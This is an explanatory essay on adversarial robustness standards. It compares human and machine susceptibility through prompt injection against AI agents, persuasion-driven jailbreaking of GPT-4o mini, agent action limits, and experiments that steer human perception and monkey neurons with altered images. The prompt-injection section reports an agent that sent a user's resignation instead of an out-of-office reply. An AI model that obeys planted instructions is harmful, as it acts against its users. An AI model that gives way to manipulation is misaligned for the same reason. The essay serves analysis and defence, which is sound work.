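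Article 15 sets no numerical pass mark and doesn't mention human ability. The article before it requires that human overseers be able to step in. Cars and aircraft have their own EU approval laws, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the European Commission has to take the article into account when it writes AI rules under those laws.

NIST's voluntary 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they occur. It also reviews defences such as adversarial training and randomized smoothing. It mentions human perception in describing changes that people often don't notice, but it doesn't recommend human performance as a target. For applications built on language models, it suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed whenever the model reads untrusted material, and restrict what the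 model can then do.

Both texts are therefore closer to the threat-based view than to a human standard, but neither specifies which attacker to assume, which is the hardest step in the threat-based approach. Two suppliers of the same camera could assume very different attackers and both call their robustness appropriate. An authority would need to examine the assumed attacker as closely as the test results.

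### Deceived people and deceived agents

Developers of AI agents compare their systems with people. An agent is a language model that acts for a user, such as by reading email or buying things online. Attackers plant instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. This is called prompt injection, though NIST uses the term agent hijacking. In one case from OpenAI's own testing, a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

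OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injections as a type of social engineering, the security term for manipulating people, and likens them to phishing emails. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem with online scams, which are unlikely ever to disappear. Its goal is for users to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", which is a human standard, though an idealized one.

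Some experimental evidence supports the comparison by suggesting that a model trained on human writing can pick up some human weaknesses. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested well-known persuasion tactics on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. With the tactics, the model agreed to 72% of requests it should have refused, compared with 33% for the same requests without them. The study tested one small model, now old, and the pressure came directly from the user, so the results don't show how agents respond to planted instructions.

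The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argues that scams exploit inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from an attacker's. People can be trained, but only the developer can fix the model, and comparing its failures to scams may make them seem acceptable.

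The point about training is weaker than it sounds. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system with ten simulated phishing emails over eight months. Trained staff failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. The choice of email mattered far more, with about 1.8% of recipients falling for the least effective one and 30.8% for the most effective. By the end, more than half of the staff had fallen for at least one. In an earlier study of six American health care organisations, Gordon, Wright and colleagues (2019) found that recipients clicked on 14.2% of nearly three million simulated phishing emails.

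Recent models do better than that in reported tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) puts the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from summer 2026, at about 0.05% for attacks delivered directly in chat, and higher for attacks delivered through outside content. OpenAI reports a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest direct test. According to The Decoder, about 3.8% of a stronger set of attacks succeed.

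| Who was tested | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Staff at six health care organisations | 14.2% |
| Hospital staff, least effective email | 1.8% |
| Hospital staff, most effective email | 30.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stronger attacks | About 3.8% |

The evidence doesn't show that the model has passed a human-level test, because clicking a link is often only the first step of a fraud, and the attacks on the model were of a different kind. Success rates also depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, and nobody has run a comparable search for the messages that work best on people.

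Even true human-level robustness would offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each strong attack has an independent 3.8% chance of success, the attacker is more likely than not to succeed within 18 attempts and has a 98% chance of succeeding within 100.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Employers guard against phishing without waiting for staff who never fall for it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes the same approach to AI. It describes a customer service worker who can give refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead. The company's software caps the refunds, which limits how much a successful lie can cost. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a human worker would be under in the agent's place.

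The arithmetic is similar to that for the runway signs. Suppose a shop can tolerate losing $20,000 a month to fraud, and people try to trick its refund agent 10,000 times a month. If refunds are capped at $50, the shop can tolerate 400 successful tricks, a rate of 4%. If the cap is $5,000, it can tolerate only four, a rate of 0.04%. A model that is fooled 3.8% of the time meets the first limit but exceeds the second about a hundredfold. Neither limit depends on how often a human clerk would be fooled.

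So the likeness between agents and deceived people is a good reason to limit what agents can do, but a poor reason to use human performance as the pass mark. The limits may need to be tighter than a person's. An agent can approve thousands of refunds before a manager notices, so the shop needs a cap on the total as well as on each refund. The programmer Simon Willison points out that, unlike a person, an AI system can't be held accountable. He would let a friend use a logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust.

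Some harms can't easily be capped. For example, nobody can recall a private document once it has reached a stranger. When an agent is about to send out information it learned in a conversation, OpenAI's software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Asking for confirmation makes the system depend on a fallible person again, and someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day may well approve a harmful one.

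### Someone still has to say what an error is

Every calculation here depends on counting errors, and critics of the threat-based view can fairly ask who decides what counts as an error. Gilmer and colleagues admit that no known formula can determine whether an altered picture has kept its content. Some of the best measures of similarity use neural networks, the kind of system being tested. Researchers who work with photographs mostly rely on human labels.

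People also set the other terms of the calculation. Someone judged that losing a runway warning is minor and that one such failure in 1,000 hours is tolerable. Whether an agent made a mistake by sending a resignation letter depends on what its user wanted.

But people can decide what counts as an error without being good at avoiding it. Airport staff know where the no-entry signs are, so a tester can identify a miss without asking what a pilot saw. A tester can also measure with a tape that a pedestrian is 50 metres away, and require a car to detect them in fog too thick for any driver to see through. Borji therefore wants the right answer to come from experts or physical measurements, not from the average person.

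This works when there is a sign or a pedestrian to measure. If an attacker has altered a photograph until viewers disagree about what it shows, the tester can't settle the question by measuring and has to ask people what they see.

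## Do changes made to fool networks also sway people?

People's answers can settle what an altered photograph shows only if the alteration hasn't also swayed the people. Since 2018, several groups have tested this by showing volunteers images altered to fool standard networks. The alterations sway people, but far less than they sway networks, and people can usually still see what the original picture showed.

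### Cats and dogs in 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues couldn't run a white-box attack on a brain, so they tried to make their transfer attack as strong as possible. They computed each change against ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. For their main test they kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. They also put a simulated retina in front of the networks so that the attack couldn't rely on fine detail that a human eye would miss. A person looking at the middle of a picture sees its borders less sharply, so this layer blurred each part according to its distance from the centre, using measurements from macaques.

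The pictures showed cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, and broccoli or cabbages, and the attack pushed each one towards the other class in its pair. It changed pixel values by up to 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet attacks. The changes were visible, but someone with time to look could generally still tell what the picture showed.

The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify it, for example as "cat" or "dog". The display was short enough to cause mistakes even on unaltered pictures, which made a small effect of the alterations easier to measure. It also left less time for feedback between brain areas, a process the ten networks lacked.

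Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to its picture. A flipped change is as large as the original and has nearly the same statistics, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the picture they were computed for. Two networks that were not used to compute the attack identified 85% to 95% of the control pictures correctly, but only 6% to 17% of the attacked ones.

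People's accuracy fell much less than the networks' did. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) present the same experiment as the first of their series in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They report that people's error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control. The corresponding loss of accuracy for the two networks was 72 to 89 points. People and networks faced the same transfer attack, but the comparison still favours people somewhat because the researchers had selected pictures that were good at fooling networks.

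In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered to make networks label it "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the changes only degraded the image, people should have chosen each option equally often. Instead, they chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups, most clearly for spiders and snakes. The changes were slightly larger in this test (40/255), but the result is better evidence than the error rate that the changes carry some information about the target class.

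The effect may not depend much on the brief display. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with about 50 people online and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% on attacked pictures and 8.9% on controls, and the difference of 4.6 points is within the range found with the brief display. They suspect that such large changes sometimes cover up the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from hiding those details, so testing for a subtler effect required smaller changes.

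### Which of these looks more like a cat?

In their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed two versions of one photograph side by side and left them on the screen until the participant chose. They computed the changes on six networks, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. The table uses "cat" as the example class.

| Experiment | Participants | The two versions | Average bias |
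|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that alteration mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The bias, in percentage points, is how often people chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like, minus the 50% expected from guessing. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four sizes of change.

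Each design has a weakness that another one covers. The question in Experiment 2 makes sense, but an alteration could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The mirrored control in Experiment 3 rules out explanations based on the size or general texture of the change. However, the unmirrored version looked more distorted, and people might have chosen it for that reason, although a separate check suggested that they hadn't. Experiment 4 addresses this by asking about both cats and trucks for the same pair of pictures. If people always picked the more distorted picture, they would pick the same one for both questions, but their answers changed with the question. The task in Experiment 4 is rather odd, though, because both pictures might show an omelette.

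The bias grew with the size of the change in all three experiments. It was already detectable at 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget. At that size, people in Experiment 4 chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time. Their average over the four sizes was about 56%, so the three larger sizes must have averaged a little over 57%.

A network that hadn't been used to compute the changes picked the favoured version 85.3% of the time when given the same choice at 2/255. To compare the two figures, suppose that the alteration determines some of the choices and the rest are random. A human score of 52% then means that the alteration determined 4% of the choices, since half of the other 96% would favour the same version by chance. For the network, the share is about 71%. Inattentive participants pull the human score towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

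This effect is too small to detect in any one person's choices. Each participant made 96 choices, not counting a few attention checks, and luck alone typically moves a score over 96 coin tosses by about five percentage points. It takes around 2,400 choices to distinguish 52% from 50% with 95% confidence. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that the participants themselves typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

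### A biased choice and a wrong label

None of these choices was a misclassification. If both pictures show an omelette, someone can pick the left one without mistaking it for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to identify single attacked pictures, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much the same with a different measure of size. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and offered nine answers, from "dog" to "insect". Changes computed on a standard ResNet-50 had very little effect on people's answers, up to an L2 size of 30, and didn't push them towards the class the attack was aiming for. Veerabadran and colleagues' pictures were 256 pixels square, so their largest change could have an L2 size of at most

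(16/255) × √(256 × 256 × 3) ≈ 27.8.

The two experiments therefore cover similar amounts of change, and in both of them people mostly kept giving the original label.

Whether a change affects a person's decision depends on the decision, which matters for Hu and colleagues' stability rule. A change of 2/255 slightly affects which of two omelette pictures people call more cat-like, but a change of 16/255 rarely affects whether they call a single picture an omelette. A car has to classify what is in front of it, so classification is the more sensible basis for a requirement. A tester who instead used forced choices between near-identical pictures could conclude that people tolerate almost no change, and would then require the machine to withstand almost none.

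### Edges and shapes

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested which kind of network produces changes that sway people more. They compared vision transformers, the type used in one of the Go defences, with convolutional networks, which build up their analysis from small neighbouring patches, a design partly inspired by the primate visual system. The researchers trained both kinds on the same data, to nearly equal accuracy, and used each to compute changes of up to 16/255. In the fifth experiment, 396 people compared two versions of the same picture, one altered using each kind of network, and chose the one that looked more like the target class. They preferred the transformers' version by 10 to 13 percentage points.

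The transformers' greater reliance on shape may explain the preference. In a test that sets an object's outline against its surface texture, they relied on shape more often than the convolutional networks (46.9% against 41.7%). Their changes also contained more edges, often along the edges of the original picture, and people tended to prefer whichever version had stronger edges. The correlation was weak (0.16), so edge strength explains only a small part of people's choices. Earlier, separate tests of the two kinds of network, using the design of Experiment 4, gave scores of 52.5% for transformers and 51.5% for convolutional networks, a difference that could have been due to chance.

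The result still counts against the explanation that people and networks are swayed in the same direction because the networks resemble the brain's visual system. Transformers resemble it less than convolutional networks do, yet changes made to fool transformers sway people at least as much as changes made to fool convolutional networks. The simulated retina, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important, also turned out not to be essential. Veerabadran and colleagues couldn't detect a reliable benefit from it.

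### Guessing what the machine said

Researchers have also tested whether people can work out why a network gave a strange answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told volunteers that a machine had labelled some pictures and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which are patterns built from scratch to get a confident label from a network. One was a round golden blob that the network labelled a bagel.

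In the first experiment, people chose between the network's label and a random one, and agreed with the network 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone then tried harder versions and other kinds of attack. For most of these, they reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance, usually between 80% and 90%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the data to calculate how often people agreed with the network.

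| What people saw | Labels or pictures to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with a random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with every label in the set | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
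| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can give very different impressions. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a guesser matches the network once on average, so anyone who matched it at least twice counted as above chance. Half of those with exactly one match were counted too. By that measure, 88% of participants agreed with the network, but random guessing would have produced about 45%. Nobody in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on half of the pictures or more.

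Firestone was one of the reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and one of the published reviews defends Zhou and Firestone's earlier measure by comparing it to a diet trial. If someone claims that a diet is totally ineffective, it is fair to count how many dieters lost weight, even if most lost very little. Zhou and Firestone's count does refute an earlier paper's claim that some fooling images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". But it can't show how much people and networks have in common, which the average measures better. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone's 2019 paper had also made stronger claims, including "surprisingly universal" agreement with the machine.

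Their own experiments show that people's agreement with the network depends heavily on which labels they can choose from. They showed people ten of the fooling images, each with the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, one picture that the network labelled a volcano contained a bright orange curve, so the choices were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People had apparently been ruling out labels that didn't fit the colour or outline, and couldn't do so when every label fitted. The network was more than 99% confident in its label, even though its 1,000 possible labels included all of these alternatives.

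The same review objects that the researchers chose the competing labels by eye, so we would expect other people to find them convincing too. This does limit what the 28.5% can show, because a picture may contain something volcano-like even if a person doesn't rank "volcano" first. But other experiments in the paper don't depend on hand-picked labels. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like patterns and asked people which of three matched a given class, agreement was at chance, and no pattern did reliably better. They also tested 20 fooling images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when competing labels were offered.

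People can often find something in a fooling image that fits the network's label, but they rarely find enough to identify the class. Neither paper shows that people are fooled. Zhou and Firestone mostly asked people to predict a machine's error, which a person can do while seeing the picture correctly. Most of the pictures also don't involve the faint changes that make adversarial examples a security problem. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known altered photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon". In many copies of that picture the change is too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so people's failure to see it may have more to do with screens and eyes than with how the brain recognises animals. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the limits of eyesight can't be the main explanation, because changing an object's colour or pose can also fool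 networks, and people see those changes easily.

Zhou and Firestone make a distinction that helps interpret the later results. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. A network that must pick a label can't express this difference, and neither can a volunteer who must choose between two pictures of omelettes. The 52% in Experiment 4 is evidence of a very slight likeness, and the low error rate on single pictures is evidence that people don't mistake it for the real thing.

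### Did the experiments provoke the errors?

Wichmann and Geirhos object that Elsayed and colleagues tested people in conditions where mistakes were inevitable. Accuracy was only about 75% on the unaltered pictures, and guessing would have given 50%. The pictures extended well beyond the small central area where people see most sharply. The classes came in similar pairs, so the study didn't test whether an attack could make people mistake a banana for a crocodile, which Wichmann and Geirhos believe no tiny change could do. They accept that these choices were sensible for measuring a small effect, but deny that the result shows people are vulnerable in the way networks are.

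Veerabadran and colleagues' later experiments answer part of this objection. They had no time limit, and Experiment 4 used dissimilar pairs such as elephant and clock. But the design is artificial in another way. It removes every good reason for choosing one picture over the other, so almost nothing except the alteration can influence the choice. In ordinary life, the content of a picture nearly always provides a much stronger reason. The objection therefore still holds against the claim that the changes make people misidentify things, though not against the claim that people are sensitive to them.

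In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue from experiments on distorted speech that direct questions can underestimate what people and machines have in common, because people can't report everything their perception has registered. Forced-choice tests are a reasonable way to uncover this unreported knowledge, but they measure only whether it exists. A safety engineer also needs to know whether it changes what people do.

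Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistics of natural images, meaning regularities that involve many pixels at once and not just overall brightness or contrast. The evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Pictures that swayed people more also tended to sway an independent network more, but the correlations were only 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Most changes that affect a standard network seem to have no effect on people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar result in models of the brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Tiny targeted changes followed brain-like patterns in the models built on robust networks but not in those built on standard ones. These tests were on models, so the effect of such changes on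 real brain responses is still unknown.

Elsayed and colleagues point out that if the brain is known to resist these attacks, then resistance is possible, and engineers could look for the mechanism. If the brain can be fooled too, it might be wiser to design systems that stay safe when one component fails. So far the results fit the first possibility better. But Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people may resist these attacks only because the attacks were designed to fool networks.

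### Could someone use this to manipulate people?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both Google studies, draws a more worrying conclusion. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described targeted manipulation of people as one of their largest fears about AI. If some of the precise control that adversarial examples give over networks carries over to brains, video, sound and text generated for one particular person might be very hard to resist. Sohl-Dickstein asked the audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the altered one. That would be a split of roughly 60 to 40, a much larger effect than in the experiments, but audience members could see each other's hands, which may have influenced their votes.

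A small bias can have a large effect across many people. Suppose an online shop shows a million buyers nearly identical photographs of two equally good kettles, and the buyers have no preference between them. If the photographs shifted choices by two percentage points, 520,000 people would buy one kettle and 480,000 the other, and none would know why. Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make them look more or less trustworthy, which could matter in a close election.

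The experiments don't show that this kind of manipulation works. They measured whether a picture seemed more like a cat or a truck, and Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an attack could change how trustworthy someone looks. Most voters and shoppers also have reasons for their choices that would outweigh a two-point shift. An advertiser who wants a bigger effect can already openly use a more flattering photograph. A slight preference between two pictures of omelettes is weak evidence for the fear about personalised video and text, which may be justified but needs support from experiments on persuasion.

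Small changes can have a larger effect on people than the two points measured in these picture-pair experiments, however. Those experiments used only attacks computed on networks without adversarial training, and Gaziv and colleagues found that changes computed on robust networks disrupt people's answers far more.

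## How strongly people can be fooled by very small changes

Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that any very small change to a picture could make people misidentify it, whichever network an attacker used to compute the change. In their example, changing each pixel value by at most 1%, or about two and a half of the 255 steps, was enough to make ResNet-50 label a picture of bananas a crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change within that limit would make a person see a crocodile.

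They argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that a 1% change can't alter an object's outline much. They cite experiments with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always went by the shape, but networks trained on ImageNet went by the texture 57% to 83% of the time, depending on their design.

Wichmann and Geirhos admit that nobody knows the answer for certain, and they describe an experiment that could prove them wrong. Participants would look straight at the altered bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". They don't say how many participants would have to answer "crocodile". A clear majority seems a fair requirement. If 2% of people answered "crocodile" for the altered picture and 1% for the original, the change would have had an effect, but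 hardly anyone would say that people saw a crocodile.

None of the experiments so far meets these conditions. Veerabadran and colleagues' picture-pair tests included changes of 2/255, just inside the 1% limit, but they measured a slight preference between two pictures, not what people thought either one showed.

### A monkey's neurons under attack

Neuroscientists, including Guo and colleagues, had doubted that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex would respond to changes as small as those that fool artificial neural networks. Earlier experiments had mostly used much larger changes, such as scrambling a picture or moving the object in it.

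Guo and colleagues attacked a network in place of the monkey's brain. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because it matched recordings from this brain area better than the alternatives. They gave it one output for each of 21 recording sites, where an electrode picks up the firing of several neighbouring neurons. For each photograph and site, they computed the change within a given L2 budget that should move the site's response furthest, either up or down.

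The monkey then saw the original and altered pictures in random order, each for 100 milliseconds. The researchers counted the spikes (electrical pulses) at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Between sessions, they used the new recordings to improve the network. By the last of the six days, it had learned from about 100,000 responses.

They defined a site's sensitivity at budget ε as

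average over pictures x of [ the largest |r(x) − r(x + d)| with ‖d‖₂ ≤ ε ] / σ.

Here r is the site's response, and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to ordinary photographs. Dividing by σ makes neurons comparable with the units of a network, whose outputs are not in spikes per second. If a site's response has a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second and the attacks move it by 20 on average, its measured sensitivity is 0.5. If a better attack could move it by 30, its true sensitivity is at least 0.75. The measurement is a lower bound because finding better attacks can only raise it.

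The 21 sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units in the corresponding layer of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two robust networks. The researchers had full access to the networks and kept the most damaging of 100 attacks on each unit, but they had only an approximate model of the neurons. Better attacks on the neurons could therefore only increase their measured sensitivity, so the robust units are at least as stable as these neurons.

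The calculation also avoids exaggerating the neurons' sensitivity. Neurons fire a little differently each time, even for the same picture. The researchers counted a response as a gain if it moved in the direction the network had predicted and as a loss if it moved the other way, so this random variation mostly cancels out. Adding up all the differences regardless of direction would have counted the variation as an effect of the attack. However, the evidence comes from 21 sites in one monkey.

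Each site responded more strongly to some kinds of object than to others, but the attacks could reverse this order. With an average L2 budget of about 4, the researchers could alter a picture from a class that normally drew the weakest response so that the site responded as strongly as it did to the class that normally drew the strongest. At a budget of 10, these altered pictures produced an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for pictures from the strongest class. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like that class.

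### Steady perception from unsteady neurons

People barely notice the smallest of these changes. Guo and colleagues showed 50 volunteers two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. When the pictures differed by a change with an L2 size of 1, the volunteers were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were paying attention, because they got 97.4% right when the two pictures were obviously different.

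Guo and colleagues point out that primate vision seems very stable, even though the neurons it depends on are not. They suggest two explanations. Perception may be less stable than it seems, and nobody has noticed because nobody has attacked it well enough. Or the brain may correct the errors, either by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage of processing.

Each attack in the experiment aimed at a single site, which may explain part of the puzzle. A judgement about what a picture shows draws on many neurons. If it depended equally on 1,000 sites, moving one by three standard deviations would shift their average by only 0.003 standard deviations. To change the judgement, an attacker would need a picture that pushed many sites in the same wrong direction. A network's answer also depends on many units, so comparing single units doesn't establish that a robust network as a whole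 is as hard to fool as a monkey.

### Changing what people say they see

In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the monkey experiment, tested whether perception itself is less stable than it seems. They had no recordings from their participants' brains, so they used robust networks to compute the changes and hoped the changes would transfer to people.

There was good reason to expect robust networks to work better than standard ones. A standard network reacts to faint patterns that people ignore, and an attack on it uses those patterns. Adversarial training removes much of this sensitivity, so an attack on a robust network probably has to alter larger features that people also use, such as the shape of a head.

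The task was the same as for the changes computed on a standard network. 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine kinds of animal, with no time limit. The researchers used easy pictures of circles and triangles to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

In one version, the attack only had to change the network's answer from the original class to any other. With an L2 budget of 30 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. In the other version, the attack targeted a particular class. People chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% if they had picked one of the nine classes at random. With a standard ResNet-50, the same budget had almost no effect on people's answers.

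The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the brief display doesn't explain the result. People still chose the target class 55% of the time when the researchers started from photographs collected from the internet and social media, rather than from images of the nine kinds of animal. The researchers could also steer people's answers towards two classes at once, such as "frog" and "bird", though less reliably.

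People were still harder to fool than the networks. Gaziv and colleagues also showed the altered pictures to a second robust ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random starting point. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did for the same disruption. This seems to conflict with the finding that a monkey's neurons are slightly more sensitive than robust units, and it may mean that the brain does correct some errors. But the second network was very similar to the one used to compute the changes, so the changes transferred to it more easily than to people. A network more like the brain might yield changes that fool people at half the size.

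### One scale for every budget

These experiments measure size in different ways, which makes it easy to misread what they have shown. Both the conjecture and the nine-class experiment use pixel values from 0 to 1. For a picture 224 pixels square, the 1% limit allows an L2 change of at most

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.01 × 388 ≈ 3.9.

A budget of 30, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by

30 / 388 ≈ 0.077, or about 20/255.

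The next table puts the main experiments on this scale, as if all the pictures were 224 pixels square.

| Change | L2 size, at most | Steps out of 255, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest attack on the monkey's neurons | 1 | 0.7 |
| Smallest change in the picture-pair tests | 3.0 | 2 |
| Limit in the crocodile conjecture | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Usual limit for attacks on ImageNet networks | 6.1 | 4 |
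| Largest attack on the monkey's neurons | 10 | 6.6 |
| Largest change in the picture-pair tests | 24 | 16 |
| Nine-class experiment | 30 | 20 |
| Cats and dogs shown for 63 milliseconds | 49 | 32 |
| Difference between two typical photographs | 130 | 85 |

The effect on people doesn't depend only on the size of the change. Elsayed and colleagues' changes to pictures of cats and dogs could be larger than those in the nine-class experiment, and people saw the pictures for less time, yet their error rate rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The tasks differed, but the effect was probably smaller mainly because Elsayed and colleagues used standard networks.

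The crocodile conjecture has not been refuted for changes within its 1% limit. That limit allows an L2 change of at most 3.9, and a budget of 30 is nearly eight times that. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that even their most effective network needed a budget of about 9 before people chose the target class more than 10% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that changes within the limit don't work, but it isn't proof, because a better model of the brain might find a change that this network missed. A good way to try to refute the conjecture would be to run the banana experiment with a robust network as the guide.

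The broader claim that adversarial examples are no problem for people is harder to defend. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish these attacks from illusions because the attacks work on almost any picture. The nine-class experiment found something similar in people, though the changes were larger and worked less reliably. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that small changes can often make people see a picture as any of several other classes, but probably not as every class.

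Is an L2 change of 30 still small? Guo and colleagues describe changes between 21 and 43 in an earlier monkey study as clearly visible. They also cite work by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that above a budget of about 20, an attacker can fool people simply by pasting in another object. The arithmetic supports them. Two typical photographs are 130 apart, so a budget of 30 is enough to replace about

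(30 / 130)² ≈ 5%

of one photograph with part of another. That is a square 52 pixels wide, with room for a small cat beside the dog.

The nine-class result is less trivial than that. When Gaziv and colleagues used the same budget to fade a photograph of the target class into the original, people didn't choose the target any more often. The robust network's changes must therefore use the budget more efficiently. But if those changes add a recognisable cat over the dog, "cat" may be a reasonable answer, and the result may be an invalid adversarial image.

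A safety requirement is most useful at perturbation sizes that people withstand and networks don't. The strongest robust network that Reznik and colleagues examined lost more than 17 percentage points of accuracy under attack at 4/255. Targeted changes of that size rarely led people to the intended wrong answer, even when a robust network was used to design them. The comparison favours people, because they faced a transfer attack while the network faced a white-box attack. Still, a stability requirement of 4/255 doesn't seem to exceed what people can do, while one covering every change up to an L2 size of 30 would.

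### Steering groups of neurons

Two years later, the same laboratory returned to monkeys and tried to control several neural sites at once. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites at a time in three monkeys. On the first day, they measured responses to more than 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust network to those responses. On the second day, they showed the monkeys new photographs with changes meant to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others.

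One site normally fired between 54 and 294 times a second, depending on the photograph. Altered pictures raised its average to 514, while neighbouring sites changed little. When the researchers targeted combinations of sites, the intended effect averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the side effects. The network had predicted larger effects and fewer side effects, so it is still an imperfect copy of the brain.

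The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may produce the same perception. If so, an attacker can greatly change the activity of neurons without changing what the animal sees, which would help to explain why perception is more stable than the activity of single neurons. The experiment didn't test this, because the monkeys only had to look at a dot and never reported what they saw. Ten sites are also a very small sample of an area with roughly 10 million neurons, and the changes to the pictures may have affected many other neurons there.

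The method would be hard to use against someone in daily life. The network predicts that no single pattern works on every picture, so an attacker would have to know what the person was about to see and compute a new change for it. Gaziv and colleagues imagine glasses that do this quickly enough for medical use. An attacker would need to put the same equipment in front of the victim's eyes or control a screen the victim was watching.

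Brain scans are a rougher substitute for such electrodes, which nobody has put in healthy people's brains for an experiment like this. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* uses scans of four people who looked at the same 1,000 photographs. The researchers fitted 14 ordinary networks and several robust ones to these scans, and all predicted them about equally well. But changes to an image with an L2 size of 5, which pilot tests suggested people couldn't see, could push an ordinary network's prediction for a face far outside the normal range.

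The robust networks' predictions were much steadier. When the researchers allowed larger changes to the pictures, the changes that attacks on these networks produced also made sense to a human viewer. For example, to raise the predicted response of a brain area that responds to faces, the attack made a picture look more like a face. These results are all predicted responses, not measurements of real brains.

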